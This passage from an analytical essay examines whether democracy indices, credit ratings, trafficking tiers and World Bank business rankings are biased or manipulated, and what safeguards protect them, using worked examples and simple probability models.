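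A publisher can also share its readers' views without anyone paying it to. In *The Politics of Rating Freedom* (2017), the political scientist Sarah Bush examined the history of Freedom House's ratings and who used them, to explain why they had gained so much authority in American foreign policy even though scholars had long criticised the method. She argued that Freedom House and American policymakers had similar ideas of what freedom is, emphasising elections and individual liberties, so its judgements seemed sensible to them.

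If Bush is right, the popularity of the ratings in Washington is poor evidence either way about their accuracy. Her study explains why people trusted the scores, but testing for bias requires examining the scores themselves.

### Whether the ratings favour American allies

Nils Steiner carried out such a test in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* (2016). Nobody knows a country's true level of democracy, so he couldn't simply check whether allies scored too high. He compared Freedom House's scores with those of other democracy indices and examined whether the difference depended on a country's ties to the United States. In simplified form, the test is:

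Freedom House score − other index's score = a + b × (closeness to the US) + error

Here a is any constant difference between the two indices. If b is positive, Freedom House rates countries close to the United States more favorably than the other index does.

Suppose two countries both deserve 60 points, but only one is an American ally. If Freedom House gives the ally 66 and the other country 60, while a second index gives both 60, the test detects the favouritism because the two indices differ by six points on the ally and agree on the other country. If the second index also gives the ally 66, the indices agree on both countries and the test misses the bias. If Freedom House scores both countries correctly but the second index gives the ally 54, the test wrongly indicates that Freedom House is biased. Using several other indices reduces this last problem, unless they all share the same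 bias.

Steiner found strong evidence that Freedom House favoured American allies in the years up to the late 1980s, and weaker, less consistent evidence for later years. Two changes at around the same time could explain the difference. A team took over the survey from Raymond Gastil in 1989, and a team can catch one person's prejudices. The Cold War ended soon afterwards, which made it less important to the US government which side a country was on. The study can't show which change mattered more.

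This partly supports governments that accuse Freedom House of favouring America's friends. Scholars who use its scores from the 1970s and 1980s should take the accusation seriously, but anyone disputing a score from 2026 needs newer evidence.

### Whether experts have become too pessimistic

A different kind of bias could affect most democracy ratings at once. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy comes mostly from experts' judgements. If experts have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of frequent news stories about democracy in danger, their scores could fall even if democracy had not declined.

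Little and Meng therefore collected indicators that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, how competitive elections are, whether leaders get around term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. They found little sign of global democratic decline over the previous decade. They accepted that leaders might be undermining democracy in ways that only expert judgement could detect, but thought the existing evidence didn't justify that conclusion.

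It helps to separate the world trend from the ranking. Suppose a country's published score is its true level of democracy (D) minus the harshness of experts in that year (h):

score = D − h

If h rises by three points over ten years and nothing else changes, every country loses three points and the world appears less democratic. The ranking stays the same, because h is equal for all countries in a given year. The ranking would change only if experts became harsher about some countries than others, for example because they read more bad news about India than about Laos. Little and Meng's argument is more useful to a government disputing a fall in its score than to one disputing its rank.

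Ten researchers connected with V-Dem, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means and also depend on judgements, such as what counts as evading a term limit. They also looked for signs that V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time, and found little evidence that this explained the decline.

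V-Dem scores items such as election fraud only in election years, so its 2025 figures for the United States on those items still describe the 2024 election. Its experts recorded the largest declines on other items, such as whether Congress investigates wrongdoing by the executive and how hard the government tries to censor the media. An index built only from election results and term limits would have registered almost no change in the United States that year. The scores alone can't settle whether such an index misses too much, as readers who think the country changed a great deal in 2025 will conclude, or whether V-Dem's experts were reacting to the news, as those who doubt it will.

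V-Dem's findings are also less bleak than some of its headlines. The V-Dem Institute begins its 2026 report by saying that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. The wider project's steering committee said of the same data that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both can be true, because the first figure weights countries by population. The United States, with about 4 percent of the world's people, lost 0.18 points on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1. That loss lowers a population-weighted average by roughly 0.007, but a plain average of 179 countries by only 0.001. India, with more than four times as many people, has an even larger effect on the weighted average.

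### India's 2022 working paper

The Indian government's most detailed criticism came in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (2022), a working paper that economists Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora wrote for the prime minister's economic advisory council. They examined the questions and India's published scores in *Freedom in the World*, the EIU's Democracy Index and V-Dem's indices, and compared India's scores with its past scores and with those of other places. They didn't collect new data on Indian democracy or rescore India by a different method.

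One of their main arguments was that a few anonymous experts decide the scores. This argument has some force against Freedom House, whose analysts each covered about one and a half places on average in the 2026 edition. However, other people review the scores they propose. The argument is weaker against V-Dem, where typically five or more experts rate each indicator. Publishing the experts' names would let critics look for conflicts of interest, but it would also identify the experts to Russia's prosecutors.

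Sanyal and Arora also argued that Freedom House's ratings of India were arbitrary. Freedom House had previously rated the country Partly Free during the Emergency of the 1970s, when the government jailed opponents and censored the press, and in the early and middle 1990s, when the government was opening up the economy. They questioned what those two periods had in common with each other or with the present.

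Two periods can both be rated Partly Free without being equally bad, so the economists' comparison with the Emergency is good rhetoric but does not show that the 2021 score was wrong. Partly Free covers a wide range, and India re-entered it in 2021 by only two points. Early ratings also came from Gastil's less detailed method. To show that the 2021 score was wrong, the economists would have needed to go through the questions on which India lost points and show that Freedom House had misreported or misjudged events. The ministry's answer on Amnesty came closer to doing this.

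Their objection to comparisons with other places is harder to dismiss. They noted, for example, that Freedom House rated Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises as a state, as freer than India. A small territory could well give its residents more civil liberties than a large country does, so the result isn't absurd, but many readers would find it surprising. A publisher that expects people to believe such results has to explain them in detail.

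The economists cared about the indices partly because the World Bank uses them in its governance indicators, which can affect how agencies rate a country's debt. They wanted the government to ask the Bank to demand more transparency from the indices' publishers, and they wanted Indian think tanks to produce their own indices.

As government advisers, they had an obvious interest in the result, but that doesn't justify ignoring their arguments any more than Freedom House's funding justifies ignoring its scores. The arguments show that the methods are opaque and partly subjective, but don't establish that India's score was too low, or by how much.

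### The reaction in the United States to the 2026 editions

In March 2026, V-Dem ranked the United States 51st of 179 countries on its Liberal Democracy Index, down from 20th the year before. White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales called this "a ridiculous claim made by an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization", according to Connecticut Public's *Trump is dismantling democracy at 'unprecedented' speed, global report finds* (2026). She also described Trump as the most transparent and accessible president ever.

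The first part of her answer attacks the publisher. The second is at least relevant to press freedom, but a president can talk to reporters every day while his government pressures their employers. She didn't identify an indicator that V-Dem scored wrongly. The White House doesn't seem to have given a comparable public response to *Freedom in the World*, which came out the same month. Freedom House had lowered the United States by only three points and still rated it Free, so the White House had less to deny.

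If V-Dem's scores simply reflected hostility to Trump, other publishers' scores should look quite different. The Pew Research Center (2026) compared three of them. The table below converts Pew's figures to a 100-point scale and shows how they changed over periods that roughly match recent presidencies.

| Years compared | President for most of the period | *Freedom in the World* | V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | EIU Democracy Index |
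|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2016 | Obama | −5 | −2 | −2.4 |
| 2016 to 2020 | Trump | −6 | −10 | −0.6 |
| 2020 to 2024 | Biden | +1 | +2 | −0.7 |
| 2024 to 2025 | Trump | −3 | −18 | −2.0 |

V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU all lowered the American score in 2025, but V-Dem's reduction was six times as large as Freedom House's and nine times as large as the EIU's. Some of that difference arises because the indexes measure different things and use their scales differently. V-Dem's liberal index, for example, gives a lot of weight to limits on executive power. A critic could fairly call V-Dem an outlier on the size of the decline, but not on its direction.

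The earlier periods offer mixed evidence that the publishers are partisan. Freedom House took almost as many points from the United States under Barack Obama as in Trump's first term, though Obama was in office for twice as long. The EIU took more under Obama. V-Dem's scores follow the party in the White House most closely, with large falls under Trump and a small recovery under Joe Biden. Biased experts would produce that pattern, but so would a president who weakened the limits on his power. Agreement between the publishers doesn't rule out bias either, because academics and analysts in this field tend to read the same research and may share political views.

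V-Dem's steering committee was fairly cautious about its own figures. Its best estimate for the United States in 2025 was 0.57, with a 68 percent interval of 0.51 to 0.62, so by its own model there is about a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside that range. But even 0.62 would be well below the previous year's best estimate of 0.75. Of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly observations for all countries since 1789, only 36 show a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

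The institute's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, was much less restrained. He told NPR that developments in the United States were "moving towards dictatorship", and that Trump had done in one year what took Viktor Orbán four years in Hungary. His comments may be a fair reading of the data, but they make it easier for the White House to treat the scores as one side's political opinion. The steering committee's statement is harder to dismiss because it gives the uncertainty and explains which indicators moved.

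### Reactions elsewhere in 2026

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, welcomed the V-Dem report that the White House had ridiculed. After the country rose from 41st to 22nd in the overall ranking, he wrote on X that it was regaining its standing, according to *한국 민주주의 지수 41위→22위 상승* in the Seoul newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. V-Dem had downgraded South Korea for 2024, when Lee's predecessor declared martial law, and restored its status as a liberal democracy for 2025, so the rise also reflected badly on Lee's opponents.

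India's government was quieter about Freedom House and V-Dem than in 2021, at least in public, but it did attack another publisher that month. In the Ministry of External Affairs' *Response to Media Queries* (2026), a spokesman rejected an American government commission's report on religious freedom as "motivated and biased" and accused it of relying on questionable sources. The ministry may have replied formally because only a government can be held to account for such a report through diplomacy.

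Even if a government ignores a ranking, its opponents can still use it. In September 2026 P. Chidambaram, a senior member of India's opposition Congress Party, pointed out that V-Dem ranked India 106th for electoral democracy, with a score of 0.38. Mathrubhumi's *India ranks 106th on V-Dem electoral democracy index* reported that V-Dem classified India as an electoral autocracy, meaning a country that holds elections without the freedoms needed to make them properly democratic. Modi had once similarly used a poor *Doing Business* rank against Congress.

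Freedom House has started to assess its own country, the United States, more often. Its *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) appears every three months, and the July to October edition rated one area of American democracy stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern. More frequent assessments let readers see sooner what changed and why. They also give the US administration, which already controls much of the money in the field, four more occasions a year to object.

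## Rival indices and bargaining over ratings

India's 2021 rebuttal didn't restore its Free status, and public complaints seldom change a score. A government that wants a different result can sponsor its own measure, regulate the publisher, or bargain over the rating before it comes out.

### India's index-monitoring project

In early 2020 India's cabinet secretary set up a committee of senior officials to track the country's performance in 32 global indices, according to openDemocracy's *Inside India’s battle to control the democracy narrative*. The list has since shrunk. Vision IAS's *Government monitors 26 global indices under GIRG framework* (2025) counts 26, including the EIU's Democracy Index. Lokmat Times reports that the 26 come from 16 publishers and that the government has divided them among 17 ministries.

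The official aims are reform, better public services and more investor confidence, according to *Global Indices drive Reforms and Growth (GIRG)*, from the monitoring office (DMEO) of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Officials also worried about borrowing costs. In 2020 Sanjeev Sanyal, then a finance ministry adviser, warned colleagues that low ranks in subjective indices were pulling down India's credit rating. *Global Perception Indices* (2023), a paper from the prime minister's economic advisers, estimated that the World Bank's governance indicators make up about 18 to 20 percent of a sovereign rating. Democracy indices are only some of the sources for those indicators, so a better democracy score would probably change India's credit rating very little.

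India's law ministry had to examine the Democracy Index and, for a time, an index of the rule of law. In confidential briefing papers, it partly agreed with the critics. The Reporters' Collective's *Revealed* quotes the ministry's statement that the country's investigating agencies "have become politicised" and its complaint that law-breakers become law-makers. It still dismissed the Democracy Index as a survey of perceptions with "low direct value". A senior official later asked other ministries to suggest measures that would better reflect India's progress, such as GDP growth, which doesn't measure how democratic a country is.

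Officials also approached the publishers. India's High Commission in London spent months trying to reach the EIU's principal economist for Asia. When she agreed to a video call in 2021, she declined the government's offer of data and said that the EIU never consults government agencies about its assessments. The Reporters' Collective found in *Inside Modi govt's war room to whitewash global indices* that officials also argued to the publishers of the Global Hunger Index that child malnutrition should have less weight. Their argument had some merit, because three of that index's four indicators concern children under five. But the government also admitted that India did badly on child malnutrition.

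Officials also tracked down seven researchers in India who had contributed to the Democracy Index and named them in government files. The Reporters' Collective doesn't say that officials did anything with the names. Staffan Lindberg told openDemocracy that two well-known Indian professors had asked to leave V-Dem's international advisory board because supporters of the governing party were harassing them, and that one had "more or less" lost his university post.

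### India's own measures

India has published its own version of one index it monitors, the United Nations' multidimensional poverty index, which counts people as poor if they lack too many basic things, such as schooling, clean water or electricity. India's version keeps all ten of the UN's indicators and adds maternal health and bank accounts, according to NITI Aayog's *Multidimensional Poverty in India since 2005-06* (2024).

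It might seem that adding ways to be deprived could only increase the number of poor people. In fact it can reduce the number, because each new indicator takes weight from the others. Both indices give living standards a third of the total weight, and both count people as poor if their weighted deprivations reach a third. The UN index splits the weight for living standards among six indicators, while India's adds bank accounts as a seventh. Suppose a household lacks all six of the original items but has a bank account and no other deprivation:

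UN index: 6 × 1/18 = 0.333, so the household is poor

India's index: 6 × 1/21 = 0.286, so the household is not poor

Most Indian households now have a bank account, so adding this indicator mostly dilutes the others. Adding maternal health could have the opposite effect, since many families lack proper care during pregnancy. Overall, India's measured poverty rate was modestly lower. Using the same household survey, the UN index classed 16.4 percent of Indians as poor and India's index classed 14.96 percent, according to The Wire's *20.79 crore Indians are poor, urban-rural divide a concern*. The difference is about 20 million people.

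The Reporters' Collective alleges, in *To show a dramatic reduction in poverty*, that the government built the index to counter the UN's and rigged a figure the index produced. Krishnan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) argue more mildly, in *Assumptions Matter*, that small changes in method can alter the estimate, and that nobody should choose a method because it shows poverty falling. But OPHI's *National Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2021) records that the government developed its index with the UN Development Programme and OPHI, the Oxford research centre behind the method. Banking and maternal care are also reasonable things to measure. The government may have wanted a lower figure, but the two indices give similar results for the same survey, and other researchers can recalculate both.

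A democracy index made in India would be much harder to check. The idea came partly from Surya Prakash, a former head of the state broadcaster, who wrote to Modi in November 2020 that India should define democracy and judge other nations. The prime minister's office passed his letter to the foreign ministry for study. In early 2023, according to openDemocracy, the government gave the job of building an index to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank that works closely with it. The Reporters' Collective couldn't confirm this and noted that ORF had not published such an index. Prakash was right that Western publishers have no exclusive claim to define democracy, but a government that already believes its country scores too low will want its own index to give a higher score.

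### The African Credit Rating Agency

A sovereign credit rating is an opinion on how likely a government is to repay its debts. Fitch, Moody's and S&P dominate the business, and African leaders have long accused them of treating the continent unfairly. On 7 October 2026 the African Union (AU) launched an alternative, the African Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA), in Mauritius. The launch was about a year late. *Africa's credit rating agency to launch in September* (Akintaro, 2025) reported that AfCRA was to open by the end of September 2025 and issue its first sovereign rating by early 2026.

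African economies have an average rating of B to B-minus, compared with BB for other emerging regions, according to the AU figures reported in MyJoyOnline's *African Union launches continent's first credit rating agency*. In its brief for the new agency, *An Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA)*, the AU wrote that of the eight African countries that started with an investment-grade rating, only Botswana and Mauritius had kept it. In 2025, the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, also counted Morocco as investment grade.

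Low ratings don't prove bias, because lending to these countries may really be riskier. A better test would compare defaults. If African governments rated B defaulted less often than other governments rated B, the agencies would have been too harsh on them. But this test could miss bias, because a harsh rating can help cause the default it predicts. A downgrade makes borrowing more expensive, and the higher interest can push a government into default, as Ghana and Zambia have pointed out in their own complaints. MyJoyOnline cites a 2024 Reuters investigation that found no evidence of systemic bias in the big three's ratings of African governments.

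Besides accuracy, another reason to have a new agency is coverage. According to the AU, the big three don't rate 23 African economies. Nairametrics' *AU launches African Credit Rating Agency* (2026) reports that AfCRA will concentrate on debt in local currencies, where it could help investors who now have no rating to consult. Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn’t a good idea* (2025) argues that an Africa-only agency won't serve borrowers who want to compete in a global market. That objection is strongest for bonds sold in dollars, because their buyers have to compare Ghana with Pakistan as well as with Kenya.

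AfCRA's independence is hard to judge so far. The AU says African governments won't own it but hasn't named the shareholders. One of its backers is Afreximbank, a development bank that Fitch downgraded in 2025 to one notch above junk. The downgrade gave the AU's campaign new energy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Can the African Union change global credit practices* (2025). African states and central banks are among Afreximbank's shareholders, so if the bank holds shares in AfCRA, governments will have an indirect stake. AfCRA also plans to rate financial institutions, which could include Afreximbank.

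Governments can't make foreign investors believe the ratings of an agency they create. Dennis Shen, a former sovereign analyst quoted by MyJoyOnline, said AfCRA's hardest test would come when markets are under stress and it has to reach uncomfortable conclusions. If AfCRA rates every African government higher than the big three do, investors will probably subtract the difference.

### The g7+ and "fragile states"

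A group of poor and war-affected countries that donors classed as "fragile states" tried to change how donors assess them without producing a competing score. Seven countries, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste, began meeting after an aid conference in Accra in 2008, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Fragile states* (2013). They called themselves the g7+ as more countries joined. They wanted more say in how donors worked in their countries.

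In 2011 the g7+ and its donors agreed on the New Deal for Engagement in Fragile States. Each country would assess its own weaknesses, place itself on a spectrum from fragility to resilience, and choose indicators to track its progress. GSDRC's *The fragility spectrum* explains that the spectrum describes stages in words and gives no number. Eurasia Review's *The G7+’s ‘New Deal’* welcomed the central role this gave the countries. They know their own conflicts better than outside consultants, and a ministry is more likely to act on a diagnosis it helped write. But a government that chooses its own indicators can leave out any that cover the police, and donors can't use the results to compare countries.

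The g7+ had more success with the vocabulary than with aid policy. In *The Future of “Fragile States,” in the “New Cold War”*, the group complains that the New Deal was supposed to reform international aid but became a technical tool. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that publishes a regular report on fragility, dropped "fragile context" as a general label in *States of Fragility* (2025). It mentions feedback from partners but doesn't credit the g7+, though the group contributed a paper, *Resilience as an End* (2025). The OECD still names 61 places with high or extreme fragility out of the 177 it analysed, so donors can see which governments are on the list even though the insulting label is gone.

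### Telling a correction from a shield

India's government disliked its poverty figure and still produced a defensible index, so a government's motives don't settle whether its measure is good. It is more useful to ask who appoints the scorers, whether outsiders can get the data and repeat the calculation, and whether the sponsor's own score can fall.

| Measure | Who controls the scoring | Can outsiders check it? | Can the sponsor do badly? |
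|---|---|---|---|
| India's poverty index | Officials chose the indicators, with Oxford and UN partners | Yes, from a household survey that the UN index also uses | Yes, if households report more deprivation |
| India's reported democracy index | Reportedly a think tank close to the government | No, nothing has come out | Unknown |
| African Credit Rating Agency | The agency, whose shareholders the AU hasn't named | Not until it publishes ratings and reasons | Unknown until it downgrades an African government |
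| g7+ self-assessments | The government being assessed | Only partly, because indicators differ by country | Yes, but it has a large say in the result |

If the rival measure covers many countries, a reader can also compare it with the established one. Suppose a government says that an index undercounts rural voters and builds a replacement. Countries with large rural populations should then score higher, including ones the government dislikes. If the replacement agrees with the old index almost everywhere but puts its sponsor 15 points higher, the sponsor probably built it to raise its own score. This comparison wouldn't work for India's poverty index, which covers only India. The sponsor must also have fixed the method before seeing the results, because someone who tries enough formulas will eventually find one that both fits the stated criticism and gives the sponsor the score it wants.

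### European rules on sovereign ratings

Governments can regulate only publishers within their legal reach. According to Jackson and Meuleman, two members of a UN expert committee on public administration, the European Union (EU) called the rating agencies "counterproductive" during the euro crisis. Officials feared that sudden downgrades were frightening investors and raising borrowing costs, which made default more likely. The agencies were also in a weak position because they had given high grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis a few years earlier.

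The European Commission considered letting the EU's markets regulator suspend the ratings of countries negotiating a bailout, but dropped the idea in November 2011. Regulation 462/2013, which the EU adopted in 2013, is much milder. An agency that rates a government without being asked must publish a calendar each December that sets no more than three Fridays in the following year for its ratings. It must release each rating when European markets are closed and publish a detailed explanation. It must also notify the government at least one full working day beforehand, so that officials can point out factual errors. Investors can sue an agency if they lose money because it broke the rules deliberately or through gross negligence.

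Earlier EU rules, still in force, forbid the regulator and the member states from interfering with the content of ratings or the agencies' methods. So the EU controls when and how an agency announces a downgrade, but not whether it makes one. An agency can also depart from its calendar if it explains why, as S&P did in October 2025, when it downgraded France several weeks early.

The EU rules have mostly worked if the aim was fewer surprises and better explanations, but they haven't helped finance ministers who wanted higher grades. Giving governments a day's notice carries some risk, because they can spend it arguing about the judgement instead of correcting facts. But the requirement that agencies give notice is public, whereas Chinese officials contacted the World Bank privately before the 2018 edition of *Doing Business*.

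### Bargaining over the trafficking report

When a government publishes a ranking, the countries it rates can offer it something in return for a better grade. The US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking puts countries in Tier 1 if they meet minimum American standards and in Tier 3 if they neither meet them nor make significant efforts to do so. Tier 2 and the Tier 2 Watch List fall between the two. Tier 3 can bring sanctions, though presidents often waive them. A country that spends four years in a row on the Watch List drops to Tier 3 automatically unless it earns an upgrade or a waiver, which gives its diplomats a deadline for lobbying.

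In August 2015 Reuters reported, based on interviews with more than a dozen sources, that the State Department's trafficking analysts had disagreed with its diplomats over the ratings of 17 countries that year and won only three of the disputes. The other 14 countries, including Malaysia, Cuba, China, India and Mexico, got better ratings than the analysts wanted. The department denied that politics had affected the ratings and said it had decided them after rigorous analysis and discussion.

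According to people familiar with the process, the analysts usually won more than half of such disputes. If they had an even chance in each one, the probability of winning three or fewer out of 17 would be:

(1 + 17 + 136 + 680) / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.6 percent

The numbers in brackets count the ways to win none, one, two or three. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't prove that diplomats put politics first. The disputes weren't independent, because the same few senior officials settled them. The analysts might also have picked weaker cases that year. But their office had had no confirmed director since November 2014, and a former adviser there told Reuters that such a gap can expose the office to more political influence.

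The individual cases are more persuasive. Malaysia moved up from Tier 3 although its trafficking convictions had fallen from nine to three and police had found dozens of suspected migrant graves. Congress had just barred the president from using his new negotiating powers to make trade deals with Tier 3 countries, and Malaysia was part of the Pacific trade agreement he wanted. Cuba left Tier 3 as Cuba and the United States reopened their embassies. The diplomats kept China out of Tier 3 even though the report acknowledged that it had not increased its efforts against trafficking.

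Malaysia's government didn't need to propose an exchange, because the Obama administration had its own reason to want the upgrade. This also makes the favouritism hard to detect statistically. Steiner tested whether Freedom House scores countries close to the United States too generously. A similar test here could easily miss the lenient grades for Cuba and China, which were not allies. A better test would have to measure what Washington wanted from each country that year. An average across all countries might also hide the problem, since the 14 were only about 7 percent of the 188 places in the report.

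Diplomats told Reuters that the analysts shouldn't behave like "purists", and that open channels and trade can also improve people's lives. That is a respectable argument for waiving sanctions but not for changing the grade, because the president could have left Malaysia in Tier 3 and publicly asked Congress for an exception. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Realpolitik and Human Trafficking* warns that the whole system will collapse if the department is less than truthful for political reasons. Honest grades had some effect elsewhere. Switzerland closed loopholes that had allowed the prostitution of minors, and the Dominican Republic convicted more traffickers.

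The office had been stronger when its head controlled the ratings. In its early years, regional diplomats had almost an equal say. John Miller, who ran the office from 2002 to 2006, gave the decision to his staff and made diplomats appeal to the deputy secretary of state. Miller said the deputy secretary rarely overruled him. By 2015 diplomats were winning these appeals, though the law had not changed.

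### Lobbying over the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It keeps a blacklist, which Kelley and Simmons count among the indicators that put pressure on governments, and a longer "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Its members are themselves governments with allies and enemies among the countries they assess, and they decide by consensus which countries to add or remove.

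Pakistan was on the FATF's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was there because of India's efforts. Pakistan's government replied that he had proved its complaint that India was using the FATF for political ends. Jaishankar had an obvious reason to exaggerate his influence in front of that audience, and India could not have put Pakistan on the list by itself.

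Pakistan also had real weaknesses to fix. To leave the list, it had to complete 34 agreed actions, and FATF assessors then visited to check the work. Lobbying can therefore affect which of several weak countries the members list, and how patient they are with that country, even when the listing is justified. Researchers could test this by comparing countries with equally poor technical assessments to see whether those with more friends among the members stayed off the list more often.

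## Safeguards and less exposed ways to publish

In 2017 the World Bank's leaders could see China's draft rank in *Doing Business*, question the people who had calculated it, and get the data changed without the software recording the change. A publisher can prevent all of this fairly easily. Protecting contributors from their own governments is harder. Removing the reason for the pressure is harder still, and may mean publishing something other than a ranking.

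The Bank's internal auditors and WilmerHale established how staff had altered the data. Alfaro and colleagues made detailed recommendations for preventing a repeat and warned that adopting them piecemeal wouldn't work. They finished on 1 September 2021, about two weeks before the Bank ended the ranking. The Bank has since adopted some of the recommendations in a successor report, *Business Ready*, or B-READY.

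### Matching safeguards to failures

| Failure in *Doing Business* | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officials told contributors how to answer | Anonymity for all contributors, and more of them | Officials guess who answered |
| Scores reflected the law more than practice | Surveys of real firms | Managers are afraid to complain |
| Managers relied on unwritten rules | Written scoring rules, fixed before anyone sees results | Some cases still need judgement |
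| Staff changed figures after the main review | Locked data, with an automatic record of every change | Someone enters a false figure before the lock |
| Leaders saw a draft rank they disliked | An embargo on draft ranks until the data are final | Someone leaks the draft |
| Reviewers worked for the people they checked | Audit by outsiders | Auditors look at the wrong edition |
| Readers couldn't repeat the calculation | Public data and code | The code reproduces false data perfectly |
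| The Bank sold advice to countries it scored | A ban on such advice, and separate staff | The Bank still lends to those countries |

An embargo might have made the most difference to China's rank. The president's aides intervened because they knew what rank China was about to get. If they had first seen it on publication day, they could have complained, but it would have been too late to change it quietly. Senior managers sometimes catch honest mistakes, so a publisher could let them comment on individual figures, with evidence, while hiding the totals and ranks. The rule would have to bind the head of the organisation too. Otherwise, the team would have to show the draft to anyone powerful enough to demand it.

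Written rules give a junior employee something to point to when a manager cites an unwritten rule, as happened with the freeze on Azerbaijan's reforms. The auditors found that *Doing Business* staff sometimes relied on judgement where documented procedures should have guided them. The Bank now has a manual for B-READY. The *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025), which covers the sister project comparing places within a country, has a section on dealing with undue pressure on data.

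The rules should also cover timing. A publisher could announce each change of method one edition before it takes effect, which would have prevented the rushed change that hurt Azerbaijan. Some decisions will still require judgement, as when experts really did disagree about China's law on secured transactions. But the Bank could have made the team record its decision and its reasons before anyone calculated a rank.

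Alfaro and colleagues doubted that procedures would be enough. They welcomed a manual the Bank had written in April 2021, but noted that the Bank still hadn't disclosed who had asked for the altered figures, or why. If the pressure came from the top, more approval forms lower down would not address it. They therefore proposed a permanent board of outside experts to review the choice of contributors and recalculate the whole report before each publication.

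### How much extra contributors help

Alfaro and colleagues wanted to make anonymity compulsory for contributors. If it is optional, an official can pressure a lawyer to waive it. They also suggested that the Bank set minimum qualifications and draw contributors at random from everyone who met them. This would make it harder for a ministry to get friendly contributors chosen.

They asked for many more contributors as well. Suppose that each one gives in to officials with probability p, independently of the others, and that officials need more than half of them to control the middle answer. With three contributors, the chance that at least two give in is:

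3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 0.2, this comes to 10.4 percent. The same calculation for other numbers gives the following chances that officials control the answer.

| Contributors | If each has a 20% chance of giving in | If each has a 60% chance of giving in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 7 | 3% | 71% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 79% |

Adding contributors helps a lot in countries where most people would resist pressure, but makes matters slightly worse where most would give in, because a larger group more reliably reflects the frightened majority. The model also overstates the benefit in countries where most would resist, since one arrest can frighten a whole profession at once.

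This supports the panel's most drastic proposal, to collect no data in any country where the Bank couldn't guarantee anonymity. But a government could then escape a bad score by frightening the country's lawyers. A publisher could make that less attractive by listing the country as unscored and giving the reason.

### How B-READY collects its data

B-READY covers ten topics, from opening a business to closing one. The World Bank's *General Methodology* scores each topic under three pillars: the regulatory framework, the public services that help firms comply with it, and how efficiently the two work together in practice.

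For each questionnaire, the World Bank consults three to five private-sector experts, or as few as two in economies with under a million people, and normally uses the median answer. The minimum is higher than in *Doing Business*, but the maximum of five is below the old average of about seven per topic. Some topics now have several questionnaires, so the total number of experts may be higher, but no question gets more than five answers. In the model, increasing the number of contributors from one to three halves the risk, and reducing it from seven to five nearly doubles the risk.

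Governments can fill in the same questionnaires as the private experts, but the Bank doesn't use their answers in the score. If the two disagree, the team asks the experts to look again, and the experts can keep their original answers. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it also lets a handful of local lawyers know that the state disputes their answers, and in some countries that might be enough to make them change one.

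For most of the third pillar, the Bank instead has contractors interview the owners and managers of 150 to more than 1,000 registered firms in each economy. Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires*, from Senegal, reports that the 2025 edition drew on 58,000 firms and 5,000 experts. That is roughly 570 firms per economy, far too many for a ministry to call. Passing a law without applying it also shouldn't improve the firms' answers.

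Surveys are expensive, so the Bank repeats them in each economy only every three years. A government that speeds up its permit offices may wait years for the survey to record the improvement, while one that amends a law can earn regulatory points in the next edition. This may give governments even more reason to prefer cosmetic changes, which were already easier to make than real ones.

The Bank has also kept part of the old method. Most firms registered only once, perhaps decades ago, so the Bank asks experts rather than firms about registration. For the 2026 edition, the experts must imagine a domestic company with five shareholders and five employees in the country's largest business city. Governments therefore still have an incentive to reform only the kind of case the Bank asks about.

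The Bank has made a more thorough change to what earns a good score. A rule can now earn points for "firm flexibility", "social benefits", or both, but it earns none if its effect is ambiguous. For example, subsidies for particular exporters get no flexibility points, and limits on firing that protect current employees but may harm the unemployed get no social points. An advisory group helped decide which rules earn points, but its members come from the World Bank Group and the IMF, so it isn't the outside board that Alfaro and colleagues wanted.

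Governments may still meet the B-READY team. The World Bank shares the schedule of these meetings and says that officials can use them to raise questions about methods and data, but that the team won't change data during them. High-level contacts can also take place at the Bank's Spring and Annual Meetings. A published schedule helps anyone looking for unusual lobbying, but it wouldn't have recorded Georgieva's dinner with a Chinese official two weeks before the 2018 edition of Doing Business came out.

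### What audits and replication can catch

The outside audit that followed the dispute over Chile found allegations of manipulation by the Bank's staff to be "without foundation", a conclusion the Bank reprinted in its response to the auditors' 2018 *Report on the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*. The auditors had inspected documents and computer records only for the 2015 to 2017 editions. The altered Chinese figures were in the next edition, which the Bank had already published. The auditors may well have been right about the years they checked, but a reader who applied their conclusion to *Doing Business* in general would have been badly misled.

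Replication is narrower than an audit and much easier to repeat. Before the 2025 edition of B-READY came out, two reviewers from the Bank's reproducibility team ran its code on a new computer, which takes about 35 minutes. San Martin and Huryol (2025), in *B-READY 2025*, confirmed that they had reproduced every exhibit that presents results. For each data file, they also published a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash, so anyone with the original list of hashes can tell whether the data has changed since.

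The public can't repeat the whole exercise, because some of the data require permission and aren't in the public package. This seems inconsistent with the Bank's statement that all B-READY's granular data are publicly available.

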